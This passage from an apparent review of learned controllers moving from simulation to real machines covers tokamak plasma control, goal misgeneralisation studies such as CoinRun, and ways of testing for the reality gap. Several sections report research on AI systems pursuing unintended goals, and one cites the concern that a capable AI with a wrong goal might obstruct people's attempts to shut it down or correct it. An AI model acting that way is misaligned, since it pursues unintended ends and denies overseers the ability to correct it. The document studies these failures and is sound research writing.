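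With 10 per cent masking, the boundary error rose to 5.4 centimetres. With 50 per cent, it was 3.9 centimetres, slightly better than with 30 per cent, but the policy lost the X-point entirely on some shapes. The best masking rate was close to the real rate. This resembles the results for randomised physical parameters, where ranges could be too narrow or too wide.

Another result in the same paper makes the benefit of masking less certain. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a policy without random masking and tested it with the same 33 sensors missing. Its boundary error was 4.0 centimetres, about the same as with 30 per cent masking and much lower than with 10 per cent. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. Masking could still help when other combinations of sensors fail.

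The policy also had to follow changing targets. Sorokin and colleagues chose 120 varied shapes from over 329,000 recorded ones and set a new target every quarter of a second during training. In simulation, the boundary error was 2.0 centimetres for an ordinary shape held out of training. For four extreme shapes, it was 3.5 to 5.2 centimetres, and the X-point error reached 8.2 centimetres.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to the power supplies, which were close to their voltage limits. The scalar system with a limited motor failed for the same reason. Unfamiliarity does not explain this well, because the training set included extreme shapes but not the ordinary one.

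Before the real shots, Sorokin and colleagues ran the policy in GSevolve, an independent simulator that connects directly to DIII-D's control software. This could provide some evidence of whether the policy had merely adapted to NSFsim's faults. The table compares both simulators with the real machine for three targets.

| Target | Error in | NSFsim (training) | GSevolve | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
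| Fixed shape | Boundary | 4.0 cm | 4.5 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Fixed shape | X-point | 1.0 cm | 2.8 cm | 6.9 cm |
| Moving X-point, first position | Boundary | 4.2 cm | 3.4 cm | 2.6 cm |
| Moving X-point, first position | X-point | 1.5 cm | 2.5 cm | 2.8 cm |
| Moving X-point, second position | Boundary | 5.6 cm | 3.7 cm | 3.2 cm |
| Moving X-point, second position | X-point | 2.1 cm | 2.6 cm | 4.2 cm |

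On the real machine, the boundary error was smaller than in the training simulator, NSFsim, for all three targets, but the X-point error was larger. GSevolve correctly predicted the larger X-point error. For the fixed shape, however, the real error was two and a half times as large as the error in GSevolve.

One possible cause, according to Sorokin and colleagues, is a constant offset in DIII-D's raw magnetic readings. The conventional controller first converts the readings into an estimate of the plasma's shape, and engineers have calibrated that conversion to correct for such offsets. The learned policy skips the conversion, so it doesn't get the correction. If this explanation is right, testing in the second simulator could not have revealed the problem, because neither simulator included the offset.

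In GSevolve, the conventional controller had a smaller boundary error than the learned policy for all three targets. For the fixed shape, the errors were 1.9 and 4.5 centimetres. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller for these conditions, and the learned policy's main advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors. Sorokin and colleagues did not compare the two on the same targets in real plasma.

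### Learning from past shots

Force balance describes a plasma's shape well, but theory is less reliable for its temperature and rotation, which depend on transport. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) used a simulator to train a policy that controls both the plasma's stored energy and the twist of its magnetic field. They suggest that the policy could transfer to a real tokamak, but they tested it only in simulation.

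The alternative is to learn the dynamics from recordings. The 2022 team considered this for TCV but noted that a new plasma shape has few or no recordings. Their simulator could predict how two plasmas in one vessel would behave before anyone had tried to control them. For rotation at DIII-D, however, there were many recordings and no accurate simulator.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Kaga and colleagues (2026) used about 18,000 past shots to train 25 neural networks that predict how a plasma will respond to commands. Each training episode used one of these networks, chosen at random, as its simulator. The policy controlled the heating, the push from the neutral beams and the gas supply to match a target rotation speed at every depth in the plasma.

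Of the thirteen training methods tested in this learned simulator, the one that Sonker and colleagues chose for the real machine had the smallest error. But that method had trained its policy in the same 25 networks used for the test, while some of the others had trained theirs directly on the recordings. The comparison may therefore have favoured a policy that exploited the networks' errors.

In the real shot, the policy changed the rotation in the right direction when the target changed, but a steady error remained. It had tracked the target more closely in simulation. Sonker and colleagues blame this mainly on a difference between the recorded and live data. The recordings contained smooth profiles that a program had calculated after each shot. During a shot, the policy has to use faster, noisier estimates. The team had tried to train the networks on these estimates, but they were too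 noisy for the networks to learn well.

Training on empirical data replaced one distributional shift with another. The data came from the right machine, but the observations differed from those the policy would receive. The recordings also covered more than a decade of upgrades to the machine, so old commands no longer produced the same plasma. The learned simulator did not include actuator delays, and some heating equipment malfunctioned during the experiment. Any of these could have contributed to the steady error.

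Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the difference in observations in a follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*. They trained another network on about 5,000 shots to convert smooth profiles into realistic live ones, including their noise. The simulator still predicted smooth profiles and calculated rewards from them, but the policy received only the converted versions.

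Policies trained without the converter did much worse in simulated tests with converted observations. For rotation, they scored −1,032 on average, while policies trained with it scored −405 (a perfect score is zero). The tests used the same converter as the training, so they could not measure how well the converter imitates the real sensors.

The follow-up also offers some evidence on whether memory makes a policy overfit its simulator. In a simulator built on the type of network used for training, a recurrent policy scored slightly better on rotation than one without memory (−362 against −383). In a second learned simulator with a different type of network, it scored worse (−441 against −372). The order also reversed for temperature. The recurrent policy's advantage in the first simulator was within statistical uncertainty, but its disadvantage on rotation in the second was clearer.

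The best policy in both simulators also had a memory, so memory itself was not necessarily the problem. This memory came from a network trained to predict the plasma rather than to earn rewards. The team ran this policy on DIII-D, in one shot for rotation and one for temperature. The typical rotation error was 27 kilometres per second, about 20 per cent of the average target. The typical temperature error was about half the target, and the plasma was too hot for most of the test. There was no comparison shot using the older method, so it is unclear from these results how much the converter or the memory helped.

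A model can also combine theory with recordings. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) took this approach at TCV in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*. They studied the ramp-down, the final phase in which operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. This phase is difficult to simulate from theory and often ends in a disruption. They wrote equations for the balance of energy and particles, and used neural networks for the parts that theory predicts poorly. One network, for example, could adjust the prediction of how long the plasma holds its heat by at most 25 per cent. With this structure, 311 recorded ramp-downs were enough for the initial training, although only five came from the high-performance plasmas that they wanted to control.

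The learned policy, trained with reinforcement learning, planned a sequence of targets before each shot. Conventional controllers then followed the plan, so the policy did not control the plasma live. An early plan failed because the plasma was slightly further from the inner wall than intended. That error increased the growth rate of the vertical drift about tenfold, and the plasma was lost.

Wang and colleagues then trained again with random errors in this distance added to the simulator. The new plan kept the plasma wider and closer to the outer wall, which helps stabilise it. A later shot had a similar error in position, but the growth rate hardly changed.

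They also retrained the model with new data between days of experiments, which took less than ten hours. After a few trial shots, five high-performance plasmas in a row ended at low current and energy. The final energy was significantly lower than in earlier shots, but the improvement in current was significant only when they excluded two shots spent on a software fault. They urge caution because the samples were small.

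For the last two shots, Wang and colleagues raised the starting current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes, a level for which they had no recorded high-performance ramp-downs. They generated the model's predictions before the shots and published them with the results. One shot stayed mostly within the predicted range. In the other, a heating beam failed and the plasma developed an instability that the model did not include. The measurements moved further from the predictions, but the plasma still reached a low current without a disruption.

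## Is such a failure one of capability or of alignment?

When a controller drops a pole or loses control of a plasma, engineers can correct the simulator, change the reward function or add new situations to the training. Which repair works depends on whether the controller could no longer do its task or was competently doing something else.

### Two kinds of robustness

A learned system that scores badly in a new situation may break, or it may skilfully achieve an objective that its designers did not intend. Engineers usually measure robustness on one scale, as the drop in score between training and use. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) argues that this hides the difference between the two failures, and proposes two scales instead. Capability robustness means staying competent outside the training distribution, and alignment robustness means still pursuing the intended goal there.

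More robustness is therefore not always better, because a system with the wrong objective may do more harm if it is more competent in new situations. Mikulik would sometimes prefer such a system to become totally confused. Mikulik also admits that there is no obvious way to measure either scale. A commenter on the note suggested measuring capability by inferring the reward that the system seems to be maximising in the new situation, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward.

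*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines capability robustness and objective robustness in terms of a system's "behavioural objective", which is roughly what the system appears to be trying to achieve. Formally, it is the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the system's behaviour. A system is capability robust if it still does well on its behavioural objective outside training. It has objective robustness, Hubinger's term for alignment robustness, if the best policy for its behavioural objective would also be acceptable under the training objective.

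This definition of capability has a gap, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 point for issuing exactly the commands the controller issues. By that standard, a controller that drops the pole is perfectly competent. To avoid this, somebody must decide which behaviour counts as a mistake. A review published with Hubinger's post makes a related objection, that it is unclear what counts as performing "well".

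*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a failure is one of capability or of alignment. The same commands could come from a planner that maximises a reward R or from one that minimises −R, and observing more situations does not help. Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one either. Engineers who study their own controller are in a better position, because they know the reward it was trained on and can retrain it under different conditions.

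### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of the difference uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

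Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct throughout. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations outside training. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment, and its agent also ran past the coin, although the two papers measure success against different baselines.

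The unintended goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better. Training also used a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so it had learned a different substitute for the intended goal than the network that controls the agent.

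To illustrate a capability failure in the same game, Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the images the agent saw. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered well but followed the partner, even though its inputs showed that it was losing points.

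The scalar system from the worked example shows how training can leave a goal undetermined. Suppose b = 1 and operators can now choose a target position r, which the controller receives as an input:

u(t) = −1.2·x(t) + m·r

Substituting the command u(t) = m·r − 1.2·x(t) into x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) gives x(t+1) = m·r, so m must be 1 for the controller to reach the target r. But if r is 0 in every training episode, m never affects the score, and training does not push it towards 1. With m = 0 the controller will go to 0 whatever target the operators choose, and with m = 0.5 it will stop halfway to the target. A few training episodes with other targets would correct this. Similarly, in CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

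*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training but different ones elsewhere, training may produce a highly capable agent that pursues the wrong objective. The proof does not establish how likely this outcome is.

A policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass training even if that goal sometimes conflicts with the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which returns lie between 0 and 1 and which stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal can pass if the two goals conflict in no more than a fraction ε of training situations. For example, if the coin is out of place in 1 per cent of levels, a policy that ignores it loses at most 0.01 on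 average.

Domain randomisation has this weakness because it maximises the average score across training environments. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary domain randomisation could produce a mouse that went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Training was more reliable when a second program searched for mazes with high regret, where the mouse scored far below the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, this program can move the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it.

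In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores within ε of the best on any mixture of the simulated situations. The theorem requires that the reward be correct in all of these situations and that the simulator be able to produce them. It does not cover a delay or friction force that the simulator leaves out.

### Telling an agent from a device

To make the distinction measurable, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The method compares two explanations of a recorded run τ. In one, the system is a device that follows a rule d from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an agent that acts to maximise some reward R. The probability of the run under each explanation is a weighted average:

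p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The weights η reflect how plausible each reward or rule seemed beforehand. When the reward is low in the new situation, the system has misgeneralised its goal if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, and its capabilities have failed if p_dev is larger.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible goal was a square to reach, and each possible rule determined the next move from the previous move and the type of square ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

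| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four paths correctly, but the researchers had constructed them as clear examples rather than recording them from trained networks. They acknowledge that, for a realistic task, sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes too large.

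Shah and colleagues add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new situation. They define capable as being able to learn the task there with a little extra tuning. The system's behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal. If it could not have done the intended task, they call the failure one of capability.

### A diagnosis in three steps

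For a controller trained in simulation, these ideas suggest a practical sequence:

1. Score the real run with the reward function used in training. If the score is high but the engineers are unhappy with the result, the reward function itself is wrong.
2. If the score is low, correct the simulator, retrain with the same reward and run the new policy on the machine. If it works, the reward was adequate and the problem lay in what the simulator had included.
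3. Ask whether the failed policy was competently serving another goal. Name the goal, use it to predict what the policy will do in a new situation, and check whether the policy achieves it better than no controller would.

The third step is necessary because retraining would also have repaired the CoinRun agent. Changing the simulated levels solved the problem there without changing the reward. For the first step, engineers should add up the rewards without discounting, because discounting can hide a late fall.

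Xu and Tran's cart is a good test of this sequence. The controller trained on the linear model had poor runs that would score badly under the training reward. The controller trained on the detailed model had the same reward and worked. This nearly completes the second step, but the two controllers' learning settings also differed.

For the third step, the failure looks like one of capability, because the controller served no goal well. One candidate goal is to keep the pole up wherever the cart goes, which fits the runs in which the pole stayed up while the cart shook or drifted. But in another run the pole fell within five seconds, and a controller that lets the cart run off the track is not good at keeping a pole up either.

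The scalar system gives a clearer answer. With a gain of 1.2 and a motor twice as strong as the simulated one, the distance from the target grows by 20 per cent per step, exactly as it does with the controller switched off. The controller therefore fails to bring the system to the target. It is also bad at driving the system away, because the same gain with the opposite sign would multiply the distance by 3.6 at each step.

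Once engineers have ruled out a wrong goal, they still need to find which capability failed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for agents that navigate by camera images and written directions. The method checks each of the agent's capabilities for errors, works out which errors caused the failure, and attributes it to the earliest of these. Tracing the cause matters in a closed loop because one mistake can produce many later ones, and some mistakes do no harm.

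### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions give the same answer for the cart but can give different answers in less clear cases. The table applies them to three kinds of failure common in simulation. Its classifications are interpretations, since the definitions were written with other examples in mind.

| Failure | Hubinger | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
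| The policy exploits a flaw in the simulator | Capability, if its objective is the task | Capability, if a fixed rule explains it better | Capability, unless a little tuning restores the task |
| The simulated test of success is wrong | Wrong reward | Wrong reward | Wrong reward |
| The policy follows a sensor reading that is accurate only in simulation | Alignment | Goal misgeneralisation | Depends on whether tuning can correct it |

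The simulated robotic fish that learned to flutter its tail was exploiting a flaw in the simulator, and the flutter would probably produce much less thrust in real water. That would be a failure of capability if the policy's behavioural objective is to reach the target, and a failure of alignment if the objective is to flutter the tail, which the policy could still do as well as before. Reaching the target is the more useful description of the objective, because the flutter earned reward only by moving the fish.

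A simulator flaw can also produce a wrong goal. Suppose a software fault recharges a simulated delivery robot's battery whenever it stands in one corner. If the real robot steers around the furniture to that corner and waits there, when it could have made its deliveries, it has kept its skills but is using them to pursue the wrong goal. The fact that a controller exploited a flaw in training therefore does not determine whether it will later fail in capability or in alignment.

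A simulator might record a successful grasp when two fingers touch an object, even though the owners want the object lifted. On the real machine, the hand touches the object and stops. The controller still earns a high reward under the training reward function, so neither its capability nor its learned goal has changed. Hubinger would call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the reward function does not match what people want. If engineers scored the real run only by whether the object rose, they could mistake this for goal misgeneralisation. The diagnosis therefore starts by scoring the real run with the original reward function.

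In the scalar system with b = 1 and k = 1.2, suppose the real sensor always reads c too high. The position settles at −1.2c, where the sensor reads −0.2c, so the controller keeps the reading close to zero while the machine sits in the wrong place. As in CoinRun, the controller follows the wrong one of two quantities that agreed in training but now differ.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which could see the coin, this controller has no way to detect the offset. If c is constant, brief training on the real machine could correct it, and the failure could count as goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition. If c changes unpredictably from one run to the next, such training cannot help and the failure is one of capability. An engineer would probably call either one a calibration fault. The suspected offset in DIII-D's magnetic readings is another case of this kind.

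Capability and alignment failures are even harder to separate in some agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that plan by proposing intermediate targets and estimating whether they can reach them. A bad estimate is a capability error, but it can also lead the agent to pursue the wrong target. The paper therefore argues that better estimates reduce both kinds of failure.

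### Does a small controller have a goal?

A balancing policy is a short calculation that turns four numbers into a voltage, so it may seem strange to say it has a goal.

Orseau and colleagues defend describing a system as having a goal where that gives a simpler description. They point to the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Xu and Tran's 2025 network has more than 500 weights, so "it keeps the pole up near the centre" is also much shorter than listing them. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule is about as short as its goal, and the same is true of u = −1.2x.

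Shah and colleagues define a goal even more loosely, as a task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as solving. The system does not need to represent the goal internally or desire it.

Others speak of goals only for systems with more structure. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. A small network that maps readings straight to a voltage probably does no such search. It could still have what Hubinger calls a behavioural objective, which describes only how a system appears from outside.

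Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent. A trained policy with fixed weights usually does not meet this definition for the same reason. But its training process would have produced a different policy for a different world, so Kenton and colleagues count the policy and its training process together as an agent.

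This test explains why the language of goals is least useful when a controller's capabilities fail. Someone who thinks that the scalar controller "wants to reach zero" would expect it to push less when the motor is stronger. The rule u = −1.2x correctly predicts that it will push just as hard and overshoot. If operators move the target, though, "it always goes to zero" correctly predicts what a controller with m = 0 will do. A goal can therefore usefully summarise a small controller's behaviour in the conditions it can handle, but it gives no reason to expect the controller to adapt outside them. Policies that infer the machine's dynamics during a run are an intermediate case, because they adapt to some changes.

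### Is a loss of capability the milder failure?

Most researchers who drew this distinction consider a wrong goal more dangerous than a lack of capability. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incapable agent can cause only accidents, while a capable one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. In Shah and colleagues' game, an agent that followed the bad partner got a large negative score, while one that acted randomly or did nothing usually scored 0 or 1. Mikulik adds that a capable enough agent might hinder attempts to shut it down.

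In these games, an incompetent agent does little harm. If the CoinRun agent stands still, it only fails to collect a coin. An unstable machine gets worse unless its controller acts quickly. At the TCV tokamak, the plasma's vertical drift could double in about half a millisecond without correction. A controller with the right goal can still cause a plasma disruption or a drone crash if its commands are too weak, too strong or too late.

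For machines like these, a failure of capability can do more harm than skilful pursuit of the wrong goal, which reverses the usual order of severity. A cart controller that balances the pole at the wrong end of the track does less damage than one that drives the cart off it, and a plasma controller that steadily holds a slightly wrong shape is safer than one that loses the plasma. A small controller can act only through a few motors or coils, so the wrong goals it can pursue are often close to the right one.

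But a controller that has lost its competence will not resist correction. Engineers can switch it off or hand over to a simpler controller if they act in time. A more general system with a wrong goal might use its capabilities to prevent this, and might also perform well until it meets a situation in which its goal conflicts with the intended one. Mikulik's warning applies to systems capable enough to obstruct people, and a network that outputs one voltage is not. For today's machine controllers, capability failure is the more immediate danger, even if it is the less troubling one for powerful general systems.

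### Agents built on language models

Similar questions arise for language models that write code or operate other software. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether such models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They usually gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

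Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

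This is useful evidence about unpredictability, but it does not separate capability from alignment. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with systematic misalignment, but an incompetent controller can also make consistent errors. The scalar controller with a gain of 1.2 and an unexpectedly strong motor will fail the same way every time it starts from the same place. All of its error is bias, though it has no wrong goal. Such failures should be common in sim-to-real transfer because a simulator's mistakes are the same in every training episode.

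*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the robotics framework directly, sorting the differences between a language model's tests and its real use into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. In one example, a user writes in Chinese to a model that operates software designed for English. The model understands the request and chooses the right tool, but it enters a value in Chinese that the software cannot accept. Switching from English to Chinese raised the error rate from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent for GPT-5, a model from 2025, and from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B.

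This looks like a capability failure, since the model had the right goal, but an experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests it could be an alignment failure. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, in which it had to ask the user for each value before answering. When they gave it a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" They classified this as goal misgeneralisation, because the model could do the arithmetic but had adopted the goal of asking at least one question first.

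By the same reasoning, a model that fills in Chinese values might be pursuing the goal of answering in the user's language. Shah and colleagues' definition would support this interpretation if adding one instruction corrected the mistake, because the definition depends on how easily a system can learn the intended task. Language models can often learn a task from a sentence, but a cart controller cannot, so similar mistakes in the two systems may be classified differently.

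### Can a person check the policy in the simulator?

If a simulator lets engineers watch a policy before it can do any harm, they might be able to rule out alignment failures there. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) makes this argument formally. It calls the simulator a buffered environment because a program learning inside it cannot change the real world while searching for a high reward.

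Their central assumption is that a person who watches a simulated run can tell whether it is acceptable. They call this the Human Validator Assumption. Let δ be the highest proportion of unacceptable runs that the engineers will tolerate, and let ν be the risk they will accept of approving a policy that exceeds it. A person then needs to watch at least

m = log(1/ν) / δ

randomly chosen runs and find all of them acceptable. The proof is short. If more than a fraction δ of runs are unacceptable, the chance of seeing none in m runs is less than (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−δm). Setting this equal to ν gives the formula. To limit unacceptable runs to 1 per cent with a 5 per cent risk of error, 300 runs are enough. The number does not depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the task.

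Watching a controller in simulation can catch a wrong reward, such as one that a robot hand can earn by touching an object without lifting it. It can also catch goal misgeneralisation if the simulated runs include the situations that expose it. In CoinRun, for example, watching 300 levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not show whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or to move right.

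Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a validator may miss something. They imagine a chatbot that makes people happier by gradually lowering their intelligence, in a simulator that does not represent intelligence explicitly. They call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leave open when the assumption holds. They expect validators to be available only for narrow applications. Machine control is one of the more promising, since a fallen pole is easy to recognise. But a validator cannot detect damage that the simulator leaves out, such as the broken wheel on Xu and Tran's cart.

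The theorem also guarantees nothing about the real machine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a policy approved in the simulator can cause harm outside it, but they attribute such harm to malicious use or "butterfly effects" and regard neither as an AI problem. Their example is social unrest after self-driving cars put professional drivers out of work. A controller that drops a pole because its simulator lacks friction does not fit this description well, because the harm is immediate and comes from the policy's own commands.

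How much of the guarantee survives on the machine depends on the simulator's accuracy. If its error in total variation is at most η per step, Lobel and Parr's argument about shared probability implies that the chance of an unacceptable real run of T steps is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ

For a 20-second run of 2,000 steps, with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this limit is 87 per cent. The real risk may be much lower, but the human check no longer shows this.

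Such a check can be badly misleading. Singh's walking policies fell every time in the conventional physics model, but in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes inside the learned simulators. A person who watched 300 episodes in the learned simulators would have had at least about a 55 per cent chance of seeing no falls.

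## Which tests can expose the gap before deployment?

More testing in the training simulator cannot reveal that simulator's own errors, because every score is computed from its equations. The system in the worked example is x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + b·u(t), where b is the motor strength. If the simulator sets b = 1, a controller with a gain of 1.2 reaches its target in one step in every simulated run, whether the real motor has a strength of 1 or 2. More runs might expose a software fault, but they cannot show that the simulator's value of b is wrong.

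*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. If driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, test results create false confidence in the controller. If the simulator produces failures that would not happen on the road, it creates false alarms, and engineers spend time on the simulator's faults instead of the controller's.

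A useful test must include something that training did not use, such as new measurements, physical conditions that training held fixed, or a different definition of success. *Physical AI* points out that engineers cannot validate a simulator with the same recordings they fitted it to, or certify a policy with the same trials that led them to choose it. Engineers therefore need to set some data aside at the start. A random tenth of the time steps from one recording would not be enough, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Separate runs at other speeds and loads are a better test. Even these become less useful with repeated use, because each decision to accept or reject a policy favours policies that happen to suit the reserved data. *Physical AI* recommends refreshing the reserved data periodically and keeping a final set for the last report.

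The table lists six checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most realistic.

| Check | What is real | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded commands | The recordings | Wrong physics, missing delays | Errors in situations nobody recorded |
| Sensitivity analysis | Nothing | Constants that need careful measurement | Missing mechanisms, large or combined errors |
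| Held-out conditions | Nothing | Dependence on the training conditions | Effects the simulator cannot represent |
| Second simulator | Nothing | Peculiarities of the first simulator | Omissions that both share |
| Real control hardware, simulated machine | The computer and its connections | Slow processing, faulty interfaces | Errors in the simulated machine |
| Supervised trials | Everything | Any error that shows up in the trial | Rare conditions and those too dangerous to try |

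### Replaying the same commands

For a replay, engineers take the commands from a real run and send them to the simulator from the same starting state. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error over T steps as

E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ s_sim(t) − s_real(t) ‖²

A replay uses fixed commands, so feedback cannot hide the simulator's errors. In the scalar system, a controller with a gain of 0.7 reaches the target whether b is 1 or 2, so its success would not show that the simulator had the wrong value of b. A replay would show the error after the first command. It would also expose a missing delay, because the simulated machine would respond one step too early.

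Without feedback, small errors grow quickly in an unstable system. Suppose the simulator is perfect but the recorded starting position is wrong by 0.01. The simulated and real positions then differ by 0.38 after 20 steps and by almost 15 after 40. Engineers can limit this growth by replaying short stretches of the recording and restarting the simulator from a recorded state each time.

A replay can also help locate a fault. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical fleet of robots that stall while pulling open drawers in an office kitchen. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot approaches the drawer the same way but opens it easily, so the error is probably in the simulated drawer rather than in the robot's vision or grip. Force measurements then reveal a damper and a catch that the simulation lacks.

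A high replay error is strong evidence of a reality gap, but a low one is weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because the recorded commands may never have tested its faulty parts.

### Small changes to the simulator's constants

Engineers can do a sensitivity analysis without hardware. They change one constant at a time in the simulator and calculate how much the motion or the score changes, as Xu and Tran did to rank the constants of their cart. The ranking shows which values to measure most carefully, but it can mislead if the changes are very small.

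The scalar system shows how. Starting from x = 1, its total penalty is

Σₜ x(t)² = 1 / (1 − (1.2 − b·k)²)

At b = 1, raising b by 1 per cent changes the penalty by about 0.01 per cent for a gain of 1.2 and by 0.9 per cent for a gain of 0.7. Performance at the higher gain therefore seems almost independent of the motor's strength, yet the controller fails once the motor is 83 per cent too strong, whereas at the lower gain it works until the motor is more than three times as strong as it should be. Training produced the gain of 1.2 because the penalty is lowest there. The penalty curve is flat at its minimum, and because b and k appear only as a product, it is flat in b as well as in k.

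Changing constants one at a time also misses failures that occur only when two errors combine, as with the stronger motor and the delay in the worked example.

### Testing beyond the training conditions

Testing a controller under larger changes shows where it stops working. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues tested a policy for a simplified submarine cooling loop this way. After a pump failure, the coolant in such a loop circulates only because hot liquid rises. The policy switches eight heaters, which stand in for the reactor, to produce as much heat as possible without exceeding a temperature limit.

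Montana and colleagues trained a policy on temperature readings that could be wrong by up to 1 kelvin, then increased the error in simulation. At 4 kelvin, the policy still kept the temperature below the limit after an initial transient, but at larger errors it did not. Engineers can compare the largest error at which a policy still works with the known accuracy of the real sensors.

Deciding which conditions to vary is harder. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) derived their test conditions from the ways a manoeuvre can physically fail. Their example is the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards.

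The policy, G-Maneuver, divides the turn into five phases with a fixed command for each. It moves to the next phase when the car reaches a set speed or heading. Language models tuned this schedule by revising it after each simulated attempt, rather than through the usual adjustment of a network's weights. The training score combined the final heading error, collisions and jerkiness. All 100 training iterations used dry asphalt and a single starting condition. The policy's reported success rate was 90.11 per cent.

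For each physical limit, Chandra Shekar and colleagues asked how the car could exceed the limit, which measurement would show that it had, which control decision would cause this, and which conditions would make that decision more likely.

| Failure | Measurement | Unsafe control decision | Conditions that make it more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns too little or too far | Heading change | Changing phase too early or too late | Switching speed and heading, starting state |
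| Tyres reach their grip limit | Peak sideways acceleration | Steering harder than friction allows | Weather and road friction |
| Spin becomes unstable | Peak turning rate | Letting the rotation grow too fast | Switching speed, steering |
| Car leans too far | Peak roll angle | Shifting too much load to one side | Switching speed, road friction |

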